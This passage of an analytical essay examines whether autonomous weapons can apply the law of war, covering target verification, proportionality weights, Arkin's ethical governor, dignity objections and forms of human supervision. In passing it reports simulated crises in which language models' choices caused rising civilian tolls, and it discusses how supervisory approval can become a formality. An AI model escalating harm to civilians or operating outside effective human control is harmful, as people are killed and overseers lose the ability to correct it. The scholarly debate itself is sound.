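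Surrender looks simpler. People may signal it by putting down their weapons and raising their hands, or by displaying a white flag, and Vestner cites trials of software that recognises people surrendering. Scholz and Galliott's minimally just AI would include such a check, but fighters can fake the signal, as they can with red crosses.

Less obvious signals are harder to interpret. The ICRC points out that there is no agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, but Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier bending to lay down a rifle makes much the same movements as one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, wave their arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy in search of a medic, and a lawful target can become protected within seconds.

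Scale makes these errors worse. Fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors is a crime called denying quarter. If one robot misses one raised hand, that probably doesn't amount to denying quarter. But the ICRC thinks an army may be committing this crime, depending on the circumstances, if it sends out 200 robots that it knows can't recognise the wounded. The ICRC (2026) repeated the warning in an August working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

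### Proportionality has no common unit

For proportionality, the program needs figures for the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage. Much of the harm can be estimated, because engineers know how far a bomb's fragments travel and armies already use software to predict casualties. Vestner describes the American method of collateral damage estimation, which has five levels and estimates how many civilians an attack may kill or injure. Another American program estimates how many non-combatants are in an area and, from the types of vehicles present, what sort of people live there. The governor uses the same kind of tool to estimate damage.

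Such estimates are weakest for indirect effects. If a strike cuts the power to a water pumping station, people may fall ill weeks later in another town. The ICRC holds that an attacker must count any such harm that is reasonably foreseeable, with no fixed limit of time or distance. A program that counts only the people inside a blast radius omits these indirect harms.

Sharkey calls all this the easy proportionality problem. Software can choose the weapon that does the least damage, but in his example of an attack near a school with 200 children, the best choice might kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Someone has to weigh the children's deaths against what the attack would gain, perhaps an hour's delay to an enemy column. The two have no common unit, and Vestner quotes another lawyer's description of them as "apples and oranges". The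 law does not specify how much military gain would justify a given number of deaths.

Military advantage is hard to measure even on its own. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage on Monday, when enemy tanks are about to cross it, and none on Thursday, when they have gone. The bridge looks the same to a robot on both days. The advantage depends on the commander's plan and the enemy's, which a robot can know only if someone has recently told it.

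A programmer can still reduce the two sides to one calculation. Vestner describes a computational model of proportionality built by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues. It gives numerical weights to civilian deaths, injuries and damage, and to military benefits such as ground gained, disruption of the enemy and the safety of the attacker's own troops, then compares the two totals. The result depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Suppose, in a simplified invented example, that an attack would kill 3 civilians and its advantage is worth 10 points. If each death counts as 3 points, the harm totals 9 and the attack is lawful, but at 4 points per death, the harm totals 12 and the attack is unlawful.

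Vestner thinks that armies will choose such numbers anyway, because AI systems need them, and that the law could become clearer as allies compare their figures. This argument has some merit, because investigators can read a weight in a program but not a colonel's instincts, and an army would find it harder to treat similar villages differently without explaining why. But agreement among allies would show only that they had settled on the same weight for a civilian life, and Vestner notes that governments may prefer to keep the law vague. Sharkey holds that the comparison must stay with commanders who can answer for it. People still make the judgment when they choose the weights, as they do with the governor's table of limits, but they make it months earlier and without seeing the village.

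### What a casualty ceiling settles

A casualty ceiling, like the one in the example of the drone and the pickup truck, does not require the exchange rate. A robot can apply it easily if it has an estimate of the casualties.

Ceilings are useful mainly because they don't change under pressure. Drinkall's simulated crises measured harm with a figure modelled on such limits, and the average simulated civilian toll of the language models' choices rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A fixed ceiling outside the model would have limited that increase. Investigators could also have easily checked afterwards what the estimate was and whether it exceeded the limit.

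But the law weighs expected civilian harm against the military advantage of a strike, and a ceiling measures only the harm. Suppose the limit for the road unit is 1 expected civilian death. A strike that would probably kill one child to destroy an empty supply truck is within the limit and very likely unlawful. A strike that would kill two civilians but stop a rocket launcher from firing into a crowded market is over the limit and could well be lawful. An army can reduce the problem by setting a different ceiling for each class of target, as Arkin's prototype did. But a class such as "bridge" covers both the Monday bridge and the Thursday one, even though the military advantage of destroying them differs.

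The calculation also depends on which strikes are counted together. The ICRC accepts that an attacker may sometimes judge strikes as parts of a larger attack. If several loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) attack the radars of one air-defence system, the advantage of each strike depends on the whole operation. Strikes that merely happen on the same afternoon must be judged separately. A program therefore needs information about which strikes belong to the same plan before it can total anything, and that information is in the commander's orders rather than the sensor data.

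### Precautions and the duty to verify

The duties of precaution require an attacker to do what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances. A program can measure some of the relevant factors, such as the age of a satellite image, the seconds left before impact or the chance that another camera angle would settle a doubt. Vestner thinks that an army could also define feasibility numerically, for example by treating a precaution as not feasible if it has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing harm and would hamper the operation. This makes the duty computable, but many commanders would accept a two-minute delay for an almost 20 per cent chance of sparing a family.

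The program's main weakness is that it can use only the information it has. Under the law, attackers should use every source reasonably available to them, and the most useful source may be a villager who phones to say the truck belongs to a wedding party. The ICRC adds that an army that chooses an autonomous weapon must still take the precautions another weapon would have allowed. If soldiers at a checkpoint could have warned the driver to turn back, the army may have been legally required to use them instead.

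Sari gives the most careful account of one of these duties, which is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. The treaty presents verification as a single act, but he divides it into four. Applied to the pickup truck, they are:

1. **Information gathering.** Someone or something collects evidence about the truck and its surroundings.
2. **Reliability assessment.** The attacker works out how far to trust that evidence, which may be old, blurred or planted by the enemy.
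3. **Legal characterization.** The attacker decides whether a truck of this kind, used in this way, is a military objective.
4. **Individuation.** The attacker confirms that the truck about to be hit is the one that the evidence and the legal decision were about.

Individuation is the difficult step for autonomous weapons because the duty applies to the particular object under attack, not to its category. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument published by the Lieber Institute, gives the example of rocket launchers. An army can establish that launchers are military objectives, but it must still determine whether the object on its sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

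Suppose the supervisors activate the road unit at six in the morning, with orders to attack trucks that carry fighters, and the pickup arrives at noon. At six they can define the category of target and set the level of certainty, but they cannot verify this truck, because it is still somewhere else. Sari concludes that activating an autonomous weapon cannot fulfil the whole duty. The rest must be done afterwards, by the machine if no person intervenes. The same applies to proportionality, since nobody can estimate the harm from a strike before knowing what the weapon will hit and who is near it.

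One of his real cases, the Israeli Harpy, shows how people and the machine divide the work. The Harpy is a loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals and dives on any radar whose signal matches its library of hostile air-defence systems. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, build the library and set how closely a signal must match. The Harpy collects the signal, tests the match and picks out the individual radar, and it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Its share of the task is modest because the signal it looks for defines the category of target.

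The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, recognises targets by their appearance. Normally a pilot assigns a target to each bomb, but Sari imagines an army sending a similar weapon to hunt for several kinds of vehicle without knowing where they are. The weapon would have to rely on visual features usually associated with lawful targets. This leaves more room for error, just as clothing identifies a person less reliably than a radar signal identifies a radar.

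The ICRC, by contrast, holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful before they activate the weapon, because only people may make that decision. They must satisfy themselves that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Sari answers that this requires people to classify objects they have not yet encountered. He also objects that the ICRC itself says instructions issued before an attack are not enough by themselves. He argues that if the law reserved every legal decision to people, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

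Sari is right about the timing, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify a truck that hasn't arrived. But his conclusion makes it harder to build a robotic force. He finds nothing in the treaty that stops an army from delegating verification to a machine, if the machine can meet the legal standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. People must do the verification where they could feasibly do it more reliably, other things being equal.

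He sees three ways to handle the duties that remain after activation. The weapon can send its information to a person and wait, which is slow. It can make the assessment itself, but nearly everyone in the debate agrees that current systems can't assess proportionality. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This last option needs the least sophisticated software, but on a road that villagers use all day, the robots would rarely fire.

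### Ships, missiles and empty sea

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that all these difficulties come from putting the weapon in a village, and that most of them shrink on a warship. There the weapon, like the Phalanx, meets little except missiles, so the high base rate of real targets makes its classifications more reliable, as in the bottom row of the table above. A missile cannot surrender and has no civilian use. If nobody else is nearby, there is no civilian harm to weigh, and the missing exchange rate doesn't matter.

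Military practice largely supports this. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Lawyers call such targets military objectives "by nature" because they are military regardless of how anyone is using them. A weapon that searches for the sonar signature and shape of a particular type of submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that searches for a model of utility truck that soldiers have borrowed could easily hit the same model full of refugees. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature and to ban those that target people.

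This reply defeats any claim that machines can never apply the law. It is less effective against Sharkey's argument, which was about free-ranging robots. He also pointed out that even the Harpy can't tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. The weapon can identify the radar correctly and still kill the children underneath, so limiting its targets is not enough unless the area is also clear of civilians. While the weapon is active, a fishing boat may drift into the area or the enemy may learn to imitate the target's signal, so the ICRC also wants limits on how long such weapons operate and over how large an area.

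An army could similarly narrow the road unit's task by allowing the robots to attack only tanks and other armoured vehicles, and only when their sensors detect nobody else nearby. Civilians rarely use such vehicles, so the robots would misidentify targets much less often. They could then stop an armoured column on an empty stretch of road, but would have to leave the pickup truck to a supervisor or soldiers.

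## Whether robots would fight more lawfully than soldiers

A force that can attack only armoured vehicles on an empty road can't do most of what armies use infantry for. Arkin thinks robots could eventually do more, and that they need not be perfect, because the soldiers they would replace are far from perfect. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 article, gives the fullest short version of the argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

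1. Soldiers break the law of war, largely out of fear, anger and revenge.
2. Robots have no such motives, and they need not shoot to protect themselves.
3. Engineers can make the robots' code lawful enough to beat the human record.
4. Armies that used such robots would therefore kill fewer civilians.

In his later essay on the plight of the non-combatant, Arkin added that if robots reached this standard, there might be a moral imperative to use them. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had said something similar about precision-guided munitions in cities. He thought the organisation contradicted itself by demanding a ban on autonomous weapons before research had settled whether they would protect civilians better.

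The third premise depends on whether programmers can code the law, which is plausible for attacks on warships and tanks but doubtful for attacks on people in a village. The other two premises also have problems.

### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence for the first premise is a survey that the US Army carried out among its own troops. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, an Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006, and asked about ethics for the first time. The survey was anonymous. Respondents said how often they had done certain things, such as hitting or kicking a non-combatant "when it was not necessary", and how far they agreed with various statements. Arkin quotes these results, among others:

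| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

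About 10 per cent of respondents said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

Published accounts of the survey differ slightly. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) report that 13 per cent of the soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of about 10 per cent for damage and violence combined. They also report that 44 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while the figure that Arkin quotes implies 55 per cent. Both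 accounts reflect poorly on the troops, but these differences make any single percentage uncertain.

The survey's bigger weakness for Arkin's purposes is that it does not show how often soldiers kill people unlawfully. An ethical governor checks lethal shots, so that is the rate it has to improve on. The behaviours that Warner and colleagues list from the survey are insults, damage to property, hitting and kicking, and bending or ignoring the rules of engagement. Respondents also judged for themselves what was "necessary", and a soldier who would allow torture has not necessarily tortured anyone. Finally, these were troops from one country fighting insurgents among civilians, whereas Arkin proposes his robots for wars between states and says they are not a short-term answer for counterinsurgency.

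Some evidence also suggests that the human record can improve. After a second survey in 2007 gave similar results, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under his command. Leaders held discussions of 60 to 90 minutes with their own subordinates, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 afterwards. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share who had seen a comrade mistreat a non-combatant fell from 8.6 to 2.9 per cent. The share willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 42 to 64 per cent. Hitting and kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance.

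This was not a randomised trial, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. But the second group had seen more combat, and soldiers who spent longer in Iraq generally behaved worse, so the improvement is hard to dismiss. Arkin had concluded that it was unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the law of war on the battlefield, even with training, but he probably gave up on training too early.

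The same study supports his view of what causes misconduct, because combat was the strongest predictor. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds that a soldier had mistreated a non-combatant by about 7 per cent, so ten points roughly doubled them. Post-traumatic stress made no difference once Warner and colleagues had allowed for combat. The estimate rests on only 28 soldiers who admitted mistreatment, but it fits the idea that fighting itself makes people behave worse, which should not happen to a robot.

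### What a robot lacks

A robot has no desire to avenge dead friends. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait for a better look at a man with a long object on his shoulder, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot. How long it waits will depend partly on its price. Arkin assumes that a commander can sacrifice a robot without reservation, but a commander with 200 expensive robots and no replacements might well have them programmed to shoot sooner.

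Arkin's best example of human error is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. He attributes the disaster partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Robots need not have this weakness, but the mix of people in the training pictures can bias a robot's classifier in much the same way.

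Robots lack murderous rage, but they also lack some emotions that save lives, such as reluctance to kill. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Arkin uses the figure, which historians have since disputed, to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. If it is even roughly right, reluctance to kill was far more common than murderous rage.

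The second premise also leaves out unlawful killings that have little to do with emotion. Arkin takes from the scholar Hugo Slim a list of reasons why people kill civilians in war, which includes revenge and recklessness but also genocide, looting, punishing a population and the belief that killing civilians will help to win. Arkin answers that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but it is not alien to the governments that would own the robots, and a robot could carry out a policy of starving or shelling civilians without hating them.

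### A mistake in every robot

Suppose that soldiers holding the road would wrongly kill four villagers a month, in separate incidents. The robots never make that kind of mistake, but their shared software has a flaw, and each month there is a 1 per cent chance that something triggers it, such as the local school adopting a uniform that looks like the enemy's. If that happens, the robots kill 100 people before the supervisors can stop them all. The robots' expected toll is one death a month, a quarter of the soldiers', so they pass Arkin's test comfortably.

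A trial would probably make the robots look even better. With a 1 per cent chance of an incident each month, the chance of 50 months without one is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. An army could therefore run the robots for more than four years, see no wrongful deaths, and conclude that they were harmless. An enemy who found the flaw could also trigger it on purpose, and the 1 per cent figure would then no longer apply.

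One advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a flaw can correct it in all 200 robots overnight, which is impossible with a brigade of soldiers. But Arkin compares the average number of deaths, and we can tell little from an average about how bad the worst month could be.

### Soldiers with the same equipment

Arkin compares the robots of the future with the soldiers of 2006. An army that could build those robots could also give its soldiers much of the same technology, or let people operate the robots by remote control. Arkin gives six reasons why robots might do better, and most of them do not require a robot that decides for itself when to fire:

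| Arkin's reason | Must the robot decide for itself? |
|---|---|
| It need not shoot in self-defence | No. A remote operator is out of danger too |
| It has better sensors | No. They can send their data to a person |
| It has no fear or anger | Yes, although a remote operator has less to fear than a soldier on the road |
| It avoids scenario fulfilment | Yes, if its software has no similar fault |
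| It combines information faster | Partly. Software can do this for a person, who then needs time to decide |
| It records violations by all parties | No. An unarmed robot could do this |

So the case for making robots autonomous is much narrower than the case for using robots at all, and rests mainly on calm and speed. An enemy can jam the radio link to a remote-controlled robot, and Arkin worries that people who kill from the other side of the world become numb to it. Still, anyone who wants to show that autonomous robots would spare civilians has to compare them with remote-controlled ones as well as with frightened soldiers.

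Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, accepts more of Arkin's case than most opponents do. In *Robots and Respect*, he grants that autonomous weapons might become more reliable than people against ships, tanks and aircraft within a defined area. But he argues that the right standard for avoiding deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians is perfection, not the human record. An army could not excuse killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. Soldiers often fall short of this standard too, but it is reasonable to demand it of them because they are free to comply.

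This seems right about blame, but it is a poor guide to choosing between two forces. If robots would kill two farmers and soldiers would kill three, the third farmer would care very little whether the soldiers had been free to spare him. Some defenders of drones make this point by citing reports that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's much more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two threats have not freely consented to either. He is right about consent, and the army may also be able to choose not to attack. If it can't, the number of deaths has to count for a lot.

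### Orders that a soldier might refuse

Soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are plainly unlawful. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of survivors and got them flown out. The case shows that human refusal can save lives but is rare, since most of the soldiers on the ground did nothing to stop the killing.

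Arkin's governor can block a shot only until someone overrides it or switches off the rule. Arkin acknowledges the objection that the military may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders, and says he has answered it elsewhere. Such reluctance would be understandable, because a robot that wrongly refused an order during a battle could get people killed.

Thirty robots with the same program would all obey an order to fire on a crowd or all refuse it, whereas 30 soldiers could decide differently from one another. If each soldier has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 per cent. The true figure may be lower because soldiers copy one another. One refusal may not stop the other 29, but it does leave a witness who took no part.

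A government that wants to massacre its opponents has to persuade or frighten thousands of people if its army is human, but needs only the few who control the code if its army is robotic. For civilians living under a bad government, this is probably a larger danger than the anger of a badly led platoon, although nobody can quantify it.

### Whether cheaper war means more war

Even if robots killed fewer civilians in each war, they could kill more in total by making war more common. Sparrow argues that leaders will use force more readily when none of their own troops are at risk. He also draws on the legal scholar Paul Kahn to argue that a country fighting to protect people abroad seems to value their lives less than its own soldiers' if it risks only machines while those people face more danger.

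If robots cut civilian deaths per war by 40 per cent, total deaths still rise once the number of similar wars grows by more than two thirds (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). No one has a good estimate of how much robots would reduce deaths per war or how many more wars there would be. Sparrow acknowledges that the objection applies equally to remotely controlled weapons, so it counts against any force made up mainly of robots, whatever is in the code, rather than against autonomy in particular.

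Ognjen Arandjelović, a computer scientist at the University of St Andrews, argues the opposite in *A case for "killer robots"* (2023), saying that lethal robots would lead to fewer and less deadly wars. Much of the technology comes from open research, and states spy on one another, so any major power with such robots can expect its rivals to have them too. In a war between two such powers, robots would fight robots. No soldiers would die, and the fighting would achieve very little, so neither side would have much reason to start. If only one side had robots, the weaker side would be "nothing short of insane" to fight, and would give in without a battle. Arandjelović accepts that an unresisted occupation is undesirable, but says a war would end the same way with more people dead. He also expects the stronger state's concern for its reputation to hold it back.

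The argument has several weak points. A battle between robots could decide a great deal, because the winner's surviving machines can advance on the loser's cities and the people in them. Weaker peoples have often fought much stronger powers, as the Vietnamese and the Afghans did, and sometimes outlasted them. Deterrence also works best when each side can judge the other's strength, but much of a robotic army's strength is in its software, which rivals can't assess by satellite.

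The war in Ukraine is not encouraging either. Both sides use drones that can home in on a target without a pilot, and people are still dying. *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Jacobin's interview with Sparrow, begins with a *New York Times* report that an AI-guided Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians. Arandjelović could fairly reply that these drones are far cruder than the robots he envisions. But he expects peace only after robots have replaced soldiers, and the period before that could be long and bloody.

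### Dignity

Most of these objections would lose force if robots turned out to be safer than soldiers and stayed under good control, but the argument from dignity would not. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine cannot grasp what a human life is worth, so a person who dies by its decision has died as an object rather than as a human being. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, similarly argues that killing can be justified only if a human being has considered the decision, and that nobody may delegate this to a program, however accurate. Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) introduces his work.

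On this view, the robots on the road would wrong the men in the pickup truck even if all four were fighters whom a soldier could lawfully have shot. Many people share this intuition, but war already involves many deaths that nobody considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the men in it, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it.

Sparrow has made the most careful attempt to deal with this. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at that person as a human being. An autonomous weapon seems to break this rule because nobody has decided that the particular person it targets should die. Sparrow also raises the objection that the robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the officer who launched it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a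 cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know who will die either.

Sparrow therefore appeals to convention, arguing that respect depends partly on what people take to be respectful, as with the treatment of corpses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. In surveys, most people oppose letting robots kill, and Sparrow concludes that using them expresses a similar contempt for the enemy's humanity.

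This makes the objection easier to defend but also weaker, because conventions change. If people grew used to autonomous weapons, the disrespect would fade along with the revulsion, even though the killings were otherwise the same. Leonard Kahn makes a similar point in a paper that Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023) published in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*. He accepts that respect for public attitudes gives some reason to avoid these weapons, but thinks more direct concerns about dignity often outweigh it.

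*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's paper of the same name, calls the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". It also suggests that Sparrow's own appeal to respect may favour the robots if they would kill fewer civilians. This is the strongest reply to the dignity argument, because it is difficult to explain to a family that their children had to face a greater risk of death so that a human being could make the decision. The reply works only if the robots really are safer, which nobody has shown.

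Other defenders argue that robots would protect the soldiers who would otherwise do the killing. The philosopher Susanne Burri, as summarised by Arandjelović, argues that armies have good reason to spare their troops both physical danger and mental harm. Arandjelović adds that if the same person will die either way, it is more compassionate to give the task to something that cannot suffer from it. Soldiers do suffer harm, and Harben reports a suicide rate of 16.1 per 100,000 among soldiers in Iraq from 2003 to 2006, against an Army average of 11.6. But sparing soldiers benefits the side doing the killing, whereas Heyns and Asaro were concerned with the person being killed. It could also make matters worse, because a society that feels nothing when it kills has less reason to stop.

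Sparrow still wants a ban. In the Jacobin interview, published in September 2026, he treated autonomy as a matter of degree. He has little worry about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, but more readily sees something wrong with an advanced AI model choosing targets. He doubted that the drone in the *New York Times* report was fully autonomous, because people had chosen to attack propane tanks and had picked the petrol station. This is a sensible way to limit the dignity argument, which would then apply little to the Harpy and the Phalanx and most strongly to robots like those on the road, which pick out individual people.

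Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, thinks the debate has become too technical. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs, she objects that work on "responsible AI" mostly examines whether a system complies with the law, although a lawful act may still be unethical. She understands responsibility as a relationship in which people who use force treat the people it affects as humans, not as data points. She would rather ask whether what armies are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. That is a better question than whether a robot can beat the soldiers of 2006, because it includes the wars that robots might make easier to start. But it gives little help to a commander who must choose between robots and exhausted young soldiers to hold a road tomorrow.

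## What human supervision requires and when it fails

A commander who sends robots to hold the road still has the six supervisors. Supporters of the proposal rely on them to catch what the ethics code misses, such as a hoe that looks like a rifle or an unmapped cemetery. Whether they can do this depends on what they know, how long they have, and what the robots do if nobody answers. Since 2013, governments and campaigners have mostly debated these conditions using the term "meaningful human control", which means that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force to be answerable for it.

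### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, aimed at the British government. A minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But Ministry of Defence doctrine described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and added that letting it fire by itself would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the system could properly assess the law of war. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a bare promise of human control rules out almost nothing.

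The group Article 36 proposed three requirements for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Operators and planners need information about the target area, why the system suggested this object, and the likely effects of the attack. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets, but said that control stops being meaningful once a weapon makes a series of attacks that each need fresh thought.

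The road unit fails the second requirement outright, because its robots need no human command to fire.

The phrase spread quickly but lost its last three words, "over individual attacks". International Business Times' *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that Heyns told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that the phrase is ambiguous because the control could be over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. An army that can switch off all 200 robots controls the weapon system but may not control any of the robots' individual attacks.

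In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) insisted that control had to mean more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) described an emerging consensus that the international talks should focus mainly on the form of human control. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November, still urges states to preserve meaningful human control "over the use of force", although the Geneva drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

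### Tracking and tracing

Engineers could not tell from any of this what to build. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers from Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory. They borrowed a view from the debate about free will that people are responsible for an action if they decided on it in a way that responds to reasons and that is their own. Someone whose phobia of open spaces stops them from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. They treat a weapon as part of the means by which people decide and act, and so arrive at two conditions for control.

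They call the first one **tracking**. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They define this with a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Let *P* be the statement that there are children at the target. The system tracks *P* if

> it would register *P* if *P* were true, and would not register *P* if *P* were false.

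A record without failures is not enough to pass the test, because the test includes situations that never came up. The system must also respond to what it detects in the way its users would want.

The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects.

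Suppose the army closes a stretch of the road to villagers and lets the robots attack only tanks there, between six and ten in the morning. The commander has watched the trials, knows that rain degrades the sensors, and knows that she will answer for any mistake. If a bus breaks through the barrier, the robots stop firing. This arrangement passes both tests, although nobody approves individual shots. Closing the road is legitimate because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can gain control by simplifying a machine's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes.

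Tracking fails when the software responds to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave good results but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. If the road unit's software had learned to recognise tanks by the churned mud around them, it could pass every trial on muddy ground and then destroy a tractor in a wet field.

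Tracing fails when the understanding is split between people. For example, the engineers may know that the software confuses tractors with tanks in heavy rain, but assume that the commander will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility but thinks the software works in all weather. Neither the engineers nor the commander meets the condition, however conscientious they are.

These conditions are weaker than many campaigners would like. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot recognise civilians, and sends it into a village anyway for military advantage, satisfies both. The attack is a crime, but it is under her control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, saying that control is necessary for good conduct but does not guarantee it. They also leave open whether the system should track the reasons of the operator, the programmer or the legislature. Veluwenkamp (2022),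 in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found an ambiguity in their account and tried to make the account easier for designers to apply.

The tracing condition also depends on how responsible people feel, which an army cannot order. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets playing drone operators had to decide whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. They took less explicit responsibility when working with an AI, although an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations. A supervisor who signs for 33 robots may therefore still feel that the software made the decision.

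### What a supervisor needs

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can meet the tracing condition today. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such weapons. The list includes whether the weapon can obey the law in this particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over. The supervisors at the command post have a narrower job, but they still need five things:

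- Knowledge of the system. They should know when it fails, for example that it does badly at dusk, and not merely how to operate the screen.
- Information on the situation. They need the video, the map and any reports from other sources. If all they see is the label "combatant, 0.99", they can check only that the software has said so.
- Enough time to look at that information and, where it leaves a doubt, to ask for more.
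- The authority to stop an attack without having to justify it first.
- A working link to the robot, in both directions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of the ways AI could cause catastrophe, lists similar conditions for any human reviewer and concludes that approval becomes largely a formality without them. Authority is the easiest of these conditions to grant on paper and then undermine. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), overriding a system should not harm a supervisor's career "under a throughput metric". If the army ranks its supervisors by the number of targets they clear per hour, the careful ones will rank lowest.

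### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

People can supervise the road unit by approving each attack, vetoing attacks within a time limit, or setting limits beforehand on where, when and what the robots may attack.

| | Approval | Veto | Limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | This target | This target, if they get to it in time | Types of target, an area and a period |
| If nobody answers | No attack | The attack goes ahead | Attacks go ahead within the limits |
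| If there are too many proposals | Robots wait | Robots fire without review | No immediate effect |
| If the link fails | Robots stop firing | Robots fire unsupervised, unless told to stop | Robots fire until the permission expires |

Asaro argues from dignity that a human decision must lie behind every killing, and he also holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda thinks that limits set in advance can be enough if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the controlling decision need not come just before the shot, but they do not accept that existing procedures will be enough for every future weapon. They also say that, with current technology, robots that start attacks without supervision in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful human control. That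 would include robots attacking unsupervised on a road full of farmers, trucks and fighters.

There is an argument that approval is the worst of the three. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI at work, treats a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process, and says that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. It favors supervisors who watch and step in, in real time, afterwards or by anticipating trouble. This makes sense for office work, where someone can usually correct a mistake the next day. A review after an attack can reveal a pattern of errors, but it comes too late for the people killed. Requiring approval has a major advantage when the output is a killing, because the system does not attack unless a person says yes.

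The three methods can also be combined. Limits set in advance could cover tanks on the closed stretch, where the law is easiest to apply, while supervisors would have to approve anything involving people or ordinary vehicles. This works better than a general veto because it reserves supervisors' time, which is scarcer than one might think, for the decisions where their judgment is most useful.

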